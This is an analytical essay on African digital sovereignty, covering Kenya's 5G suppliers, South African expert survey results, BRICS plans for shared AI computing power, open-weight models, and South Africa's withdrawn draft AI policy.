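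But a second supplier protects only part of Safaricom's business. Huawei built the company's 2G, 3G and 4G networks (Techweez 2020), and M-PESA, Kenya's phone-based money transfer service, runs on a Huawei platform. Early 5G networks generally depend on the operator's existing 4G network to set up connections, so the company that built the 4G network has an advantage. If the American warnings are correct, a second supplier also would not prevent spying through Huawei's part of the network.

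Using two suppliers also costs money. Engineers have to learn both systems and keep spare parts for each, and the operator has to make the two work together. Each company may also offer a smaller discount if the order is split. A large operator can spread these costs over millions of customers, but for a small one they could easily exceed the savings from competition.

There is also some doubt about who made the decision and why. Michael Joseph, who was running Safaricom in early 2020, said the company would follow guidelines from its main shareholders, Vodacom of South Africa and Vodafone of Britain. The choice may therefore have partly reflected a British company's policy as well as Kenyan strategy. It could also have been an ordinary commercial decision, since operators in many countries buy from more than one manufacturer.

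When Safaricom later suspended the rollout of its Huawei-powered 5G network, China Global South Project's *Safaricom's Decision to Suspend Its Huawei-Powered 5G Network* treated this as a business decision and warned against seeing it as a victory for Washington. The same caution should apply to claims that adding Nokia was a geopolitical move. The Kenyan case shows that a company can keep Huawei as a supplier despite American pressure and still bring in a competitor. Establishing that this gave Kenya bargaining power would require evidence from prices and contract conditions that Safaricom won better terms.

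The government, meanwhile, moved closer to Huawei. Less than 20 days before the August 2022 general election, Kenya's communications regulator signed an agreement with the company on 5G, AI and cybersecurity, according to The Standard's *Kenya now a battleground in China-American 5G war*. Such an agreement may bring useful training, but it also makes the regulator a partner of one of the companies supplying the networks it oversees, which could make it harder for it to treat other suppliers equally.

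### What foreign-policy experts prefer

SAIIA is a partner in a regular survey of foreign-policy experts by the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation. The 2026 survey covered Brazil, Germany, India, Indonesia and South Africa. *Emerging Middle Powers 2026* (2026), the full results from the polling company forsa, shows that 72% of the South African respondents wanted their country to stay non-aligned between the United States and China, while 22% would lean towards China and 6% towards the United States. In the previous survey, about eight in ten South African respondents preferred non-alignment, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Momentum for Middle Powers* (2025).

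Gustavo de Carvalho of SAIIA argues in the report's editorial, which he co-wrote, that South Africa is moving from equal distance towards "selective leaning". Part of the evidence is sound. The share of South African respondents with a negative view of America's global influence was 85%, up from 60% in SAIIA's *New survey reveals South Africa, Brazil, India and Germany's attitudes*.

The editorial also states that the share with a positive view of Chinese influence more than doubled, which does not match the published figures. SAIIA's summary of the 2025 report put the share at 77%, while the 2026 tables give 72% for China's influence in the world and 80% for its influence in South Africa. South African experts already thought well of China, and the main change was in their opinion of the United States. Even so, 63% rated relations with Washington as highly important, so few seem ready to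 give up either bargaining partner.

In Körber-Stiftung's *Emerging Middle Powers Report 2026* (2026), 74% of the South African respondents rated BRICS 8 or more out of 10 for its relevance to their country. SAIIA's web page on the report wrongly says that 74% consider BRICS the most important institution. Respondents rated each institution separately, and 68% gave the European Union a similarly high rating, as did 66% for the African Union.

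The survey provides little evidence about technology. Of the South African respondents, 55% chose economic cooperation as their main expectation of BRICS and only 2% chose technological and scientific exchange. Respondents could pick only one answer, so many who chose something else may also hope for technological exchange.

When asked about supply chains, 46% of the experts preferred to develop domestic production of critical inputs, while only 19% thought South Africa should above all diversify its suppliers. The question was not specifically about digital equipment, but the answers suggest that many of these experts would rather South Africa make things at home than choose among foreign suppliers.

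Only 153 of the survey's 1,061 respondents were South African, so 22% means about 34 people and 2% about three. Körber-Stiftung and its partners invited people individually, and the foundation describes the sample as "neither representative nor random". More than half of the South Africans worked in think tanks or universities, and only 14% in government. The results are a reasonable guide to opinion among the foreign-policy professionals whom SAIIA knows, but not among South Africans in general. A small change from one year to the next may only mean that different people answered.

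### Whether small states can bargain

One objection to this argument is that most African countries are too small or too short of skilled staff to play large companies off against each other. Kenya is not typical, because Huawei and Nokia both had good reason to want the business of Safaricom, which WeeTracker describes as the most valuable company in East Africa. Tanzania had only one willing lender for its backbone, and better negotiators could not have found another.

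Smaller countries can also attract foreign technology partners. Rwanda, which is much smaller than Kenya, won Japanese support for its own technology plan, and the South Korean company KT helped it extend 4G coverage to more than 97% by 2020. But KT's joint venture with the government held a monopoly on wholesale 4G until Rwanda opened the market in 2023. A country can have several foreign partners that don't compete with each other if each has its own part of the market to itself.

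The lack of skills is a more serious obstacle. Kinnes and Rubidge report that the Chinese contractor on Tanzania's backbone did little to train local staff, who then struggled to operate and manage the network. A ministry that cannot run its existing network will also find it hard to judge a rival's offer to replace it. Dependence on one supplier can therefore reduce the expertise a government needs to switch to another.

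Law can partly make up for a small state's weak bargaining power. Agbebi and her colleagues, whom Kinnes and Rubidge cite, found that Chinese contractors were willing to follow local rules and standards, and that projects brought fewer benefits where regulation was weak. A small state could require every bidder to train local engineers, or to build networks that work with other companies' equipment, without negotiating these terms for each contract. But suppliers may ignore a small market with demanding rules.

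Kinnes and Rubidge therefore want African countries to form a united front, and they see the African Union's data policy framework and its plans for a single digital market as a start. Suppliers would find it hard to ignore common rules across the continent. But governments would have to stop competing for the same loans and investments, and the ITU records that Tugendhat and Voo examined suggest that these governments seldom act together on technical questions.

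Countries can also cooperate in smaller groups. Mahrenbach and Mayer found that informal technology deals between middle powers, without China or the United States, suddenly became more common about three years ago. In 2023, for example, India and Saudi Arabia agreed to work together on digitisation and electronics manufacturing. Mahrenbach and Mayer think such deals have already brought benefits but may not work for AI, where middle powers cannot match Chinese or American investment, talent or infrastructure. The middle powers they discuss include India, Germany, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and most African states would have far less to offer in a deal than any of these.

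## Shared computing power and BRICS as a route to autonomy in AI

African governments with little to offer in a technology deal could try to own some of the computers that AI runs on. SAIIA's August 2026 article *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* argues for this. Many countries in the Global South have data protection laws and AI strategies, but foreign companies still control the infrastructure and the models. Owners can set prices, decide what runs on their machines and switch off access, which in the article's view also lets them write the rules. Africa owns very little of this infrastructure, and the article calls pooling resources with other countries "the only credible way" to build sovereignty.

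The argument is stronger on access to computing power than on rules. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) finds that American and Chinese firms dominate most technical layers of Africa's digital economy, but that the European Union leads on formal legal standards. The EU can lead because companies adapt to the rules of a large market and other governments borrow them. South Africa's draft AI policy took inspiration from EU rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

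A common African market might therefore give African states some influence over rules even if they have few data centres. It would not guarantee them access to computing power, because a regulator can fine a foreign cloud company but can't force it to stay.

### How much computing power there is to share

The article attributes 1% of the world's data-centre capacity to Africa and roughly 86% to the United States and China together. It links to sources for several claims but gives none for the 1%. It also does not define capacity, which could mean electricity supply, floor space or the number of chips. The figures are best taken as rough orders of magnitude.

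Even so, the figures raise a problem for the plan. If they are about right, they leave around 13% for all other countries outside Africa, including Brazil, India, Russia, Japan and those in Europe. The article says BRICS has greater collective capacity, but much of it is probably Chinese.

The hyperscalers' share of nearly two-thirds is of the cloud market, so it can't be added to the data-centre figures. It also leaves out Huawei Cloud, an important competitor in Africa. African Business' *Building AI on African terms*, in which Jili develops his argument, lists Huawei Cloud with the three American companies among the few foreign providers that dominate the continent's cloud services.

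How computers are used matters as well as how many there are. To train a large model, a company runs thousands of chips for weeks, adjusting the model's parameters to fit enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer questions takes far less computing power, and a small model may need only one chip. African data centres mostly run models trained elsewhere. Researchers call countries in this position the "Compute South", and those with the capacity for training the "Compute North".

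### Who controls each layer

African governments have more control over electricity than over any other layer, but many don't have enough electricity. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre that would have drawn a third of the country's generating capacity. Kenya exercised its sovereignty, since no foreign company could overrule the decision, but it was left without the computing power. South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, projects electricity shortfalls as its coal plants retire.

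African governments have almost no control over the supply of AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading ones, and the US government restricts who may buy them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It largely exempted 18 allies, none of them African. African buyers escaped the limits because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect.

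This dependence remains even when a data centre is locally owned. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, has built what it calls an AI factory, a data centre for training and running models. It uses Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia is both a shareholder in Cassava and its cloud partner. Local ownership is still valuable because it lets an African company decide who uses the machines and what to charge them, but the company needs Nvidia's cooperation to expand or to replace old chips.

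African developers can be more autonomous in AI models. InkubaLM, a language model trained in isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages, is one of the few that African teams both built and own. It cannot replace the leading American and Chinese systems, but its small size makes it cheaper to train and run, and it serves languages that large companies often neglect.

Law is the layer governments can change most directly. Jili accepts that governments have good reason to keep sensitive health, security and electoral data inside the country, but he warns that broader rules on keeping data in the country can cut local companies off from foreign datasets and shared computing systems they need to grow.

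### What Chinese models and chips can provide

With a closed model, customers send their questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or refuse to serve a country. An open-weight model is a set of files that a ministry or start-up can download and run on its own machines. Confidential data can stay on those machines, and the US government cannot switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. The user can also train the model further on local languages or legal texts.

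According to the article, Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama, because the Chinese models' weights can be downloaded. The Singaporean case does not support this explanation well. Llama's weights can be downloaded too, so Singapore must have had another reason to prefer Qwen.

Open weights also leave the user dependent in several ways. CIO South Africa's *Open weights, open futures* explains that the developer may keep the training data, code and methods secret. The user can then adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check everything it learned from. Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems, and a country that relies on free releases has no right to the next one. In an article summarised by UMass Amherst (2026), Carolina Rossini, a professor there, argues that lasting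 independence would require international standards for openness and broader access to computing infrastructure.

A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, but the article understates the value of open weights, because African data centres already run models. A country with a modest data centre could make good use of a downloaded model long before it could train its own.

China seems less able to supply the chips. According to the article, the United States has around three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI, which leaves China and the rest of the world to share the remaining quarter. China's own AI companies would probably have first claim on any chips its manufacturers can make.

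Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as network equipment, could probably equip some African data centres to run models. It is less likely to supply enough chips to train leading models in Africa, and a buyer would still be replacing one foreign supplier with another.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft based AI governance on constitutional rights and proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harms caused by AI. At least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. This attempt by South Africa to write its own AI rules failed for reasons that had little to do with who owned the computing hardware.

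The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" and promised consequences for those responsible. The SAIIA article states as fact that his department used generative AI to draft the policy, but Malatsi said only that unverified AI-generated citations were "the most plausible explanation".

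Replacing the draft has been slow. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the policy could be reworked, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The government also brought in an independent expert panel. The technology investor Prosus (2026) praised this as choosing "rigour over haste" but urged the government to move quickly. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi said in September that a new draft would be ready by March. The public can comment only after the draft goes to Cabinet, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, so a final policy is unlikely before mid-2027.

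TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials rewriting the draft policy told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them on it. The parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

Checking 67 references or setting up a commission did not require South Africa to own any AI chips. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026), a commentary on the country's AI factories, calls infrastructure without law "a foundation without walls". This usefully corrects the SAIIA article, which dismisses laws and declarations as the attainable but insufficient part of sovereignty. If nobody sets rules for a locally owned data centre, its owners will decide how to use it, and they may serve the public no better than a foreign company would.

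South Africa has kept dealing with both powers. In July 2026 it was one of 29 countries that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated and which is based in Shanghai. Russia and Brazil also joined, but the United States did not. In August Malatsi said that South Africa would align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI*).

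Ramaphosa then took eight ministers to Silicon Valley in November. Tlhabi (2026) argued in *Beyond photo ops* that a delegation of that size owed the public an explanation of what South Africa expected to gain, and called for AI deals that protect sovereignty, jobs and data.

### What BRICS could provide

The article proposes that the New Development Bank lend money for shared computing centres, and that BRICS countries negotiate together for access to chips. It suggests that South Africa build on its state-owned high-performance computing centre, which other countries in the region already share. ORF America's *Bridging the AI Divide* similarly proposes a BRICS "AI Compute Hub" where members would develop models and applications together.

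European countries already share computers in this way. In October 2026 the news site TechCentral reported that LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, could help close South Africa's AI computing gap. A European Union body owns LUMI, a group of European countries shares the cost, and researchers apply for time on it. LUMI's owners can decide who uses the machine, which is the kind of control advocated in the SAIIA article, but they depend on the American company AMD for its processors.

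BRICS has so far mostly produced statements on AI. In 2025 its leaders called for an inclusive, representative global governance framework based on sovereignty and development, according to The African (2025). Members have also agreed a BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding. The SAIIA article admits that such initiatives have created room for alternative rules without adding "a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

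SAIIA's other work on BRICS suggests that the bank is the more promising half of the plan. SAIIA's *Life After Expansion* found that the group has more than 180 mechanisms, such as working groups and councils, but no permanent staff to support them. Brazil had to halve its planned meetings when it held the chair. Finance and agriculture produced concrete results, while other areas had few public results after several years. The study contrasts the New Development Bank's formal structure with the group's looser political arrangements and finds that BRICS does better where it has a clear mandate and committed money. A loan for a computing centre would fit that pattern.

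The bank would still need a good project to lend to. SAIIA's *Common Ground* (2026), which came out of a closed retreat in May for researchers from South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, recommends that the three countries prepare a joint proposal to the bank. Egypt and South Africa are members of the bank, and Ethiopia is joining. The document's three economic priorities are industrialisation, energy and minerals, and finance and payments. They do not include shared computing power, although India had made AI for development a priority for its year as BRICS chair.

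The three countries also have no regular way to agree on such a proposal. *Common Ground* cites a count of more than 190 BRICS mechanisms, none of which lets the African members consult one another. SAIIA's *Diversification Without Coordination* also finds no coordination mechanism and adds that the countries' national priorities differ. The retreat's participants attributed the gap partly to timing, since South Africa was the only African member until 2024. They also recognised that a government may prefer to negotiate alone to hedge. They proposed a light arrangement in which the three would compare positions before each summit and take turns as convenor.

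The retreat's organisers used an AI tool to turn recordings and notes into a first draft overnight. Participants then corrected the draft and checked its figures and attributions against the record. A month earlier, Malatsi had withdrawn the AI policy because nobody had checked it in this way.

Buying chips together looks much harder. A group of buyers can get better terms if the seller wants their business, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, Russia and Iran, all BRICS members. South Africa or Brazil could find it harder to get American chips if it applied alongside them. China also makes its own chips, so it would be a seller as well as a buyer. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists other obstacles to BRICS cooperation on AI, including differing laws, unequal dependence on Western technology and different ideas of what sovereignty means. A smaller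 group of African states, or one that included India and Brazil, might have a better chance of buying American chips.

Metelerkamp (2026) reported in *Ramaphosa urges caution on AI advancements, echoing developers* that Ramaphosa called on BRICS, at its New Delhi summit on 13 September 2026, to establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He compared it with the oversight that is standard in other industries that affect human safety. Such a mechanism would cost much less than many data centres and could give its members some influence over rules. But its scientists could test a closed model thoroughly only if the company that owned it cooperated, whereas anyone with enough computing power can examine an open-weight model.

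### Dependence and cost

Drawing on research in Kenya, Jili raises a more basic objection, that pursuing digital sovereignty can deepen dependence. Kenya's programmes to train workers in AI, cybersecurity and data science are meant to make the country more independent, but he finds that they also bring global technology companies into public institutions, fit education to foreign demand and prepare people for lower-paid work in the industry. Kenyan workers have earned less than $2 an hour labelling toxic content for the developers of major AI systems. Governments treat the number of people trained as progress, even though ownership has not changed.

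This criticism is strong against training schemes and laws that only require local storage, but weaker against the SAIIA article, which also regards ownership as decisive. Jili thinks Africa needs more data-centre capacity, but considers it insufficient if foreign firms finance, own or run it. Shared centres could also fall short by his standard if a Chinese or American contractor built and operated them and local engineers learned little.

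Jili also sees opportunities that the article mostly overlooks. African start-ups use ChatGPT and DeepSeek to build legal, financial and health services suited to local languages and regulations. They do not own the models, but they can make money from them and sometimes switch between them. Jili thinks African governments should aim for bargaining power, since complete independence is unrealistic for now. This is close to the article's definition of sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies.

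Cost is a harder objection to answer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that computing infrastructure, good datasets and specialised staff are scarce and expensive, though it thinks developing countries can get more from what they have by pooling it. AI chips also lose value quickly as faster ones appear, so a government could still be repaying the loan for its machines after they had become obsolete. An idle data centre costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, whereas a cloud customer can pay only for what it uses. If several countries shared a centre, that would help keep it busy, but only if they could agree on where to build it and who would get priority.

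An opinion article in the Mail & Guardian recommends partnerships with companies such as Cassava because governments often lack the expertise, capital or time to commission AI infrastructure themselves. This would spread the risk but also mean sharing control. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* also offers alternatives to sharing sovereignty with other countries, such as specialising in one part of the AI supply chain or using AI from several countries as a hedge.

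The SAIIA article's case for shared computing power is most convincing on a small scale, and it does not propose matching the hyperscalers. African governments could share a data centre that ran open-weight models on health records and other sensitive data, and rent computing power for everything else. They would still have to import chips, but far fewer than training large models would require. If a supplier later cut them off, the chips they already owned would keep working until they wore out.
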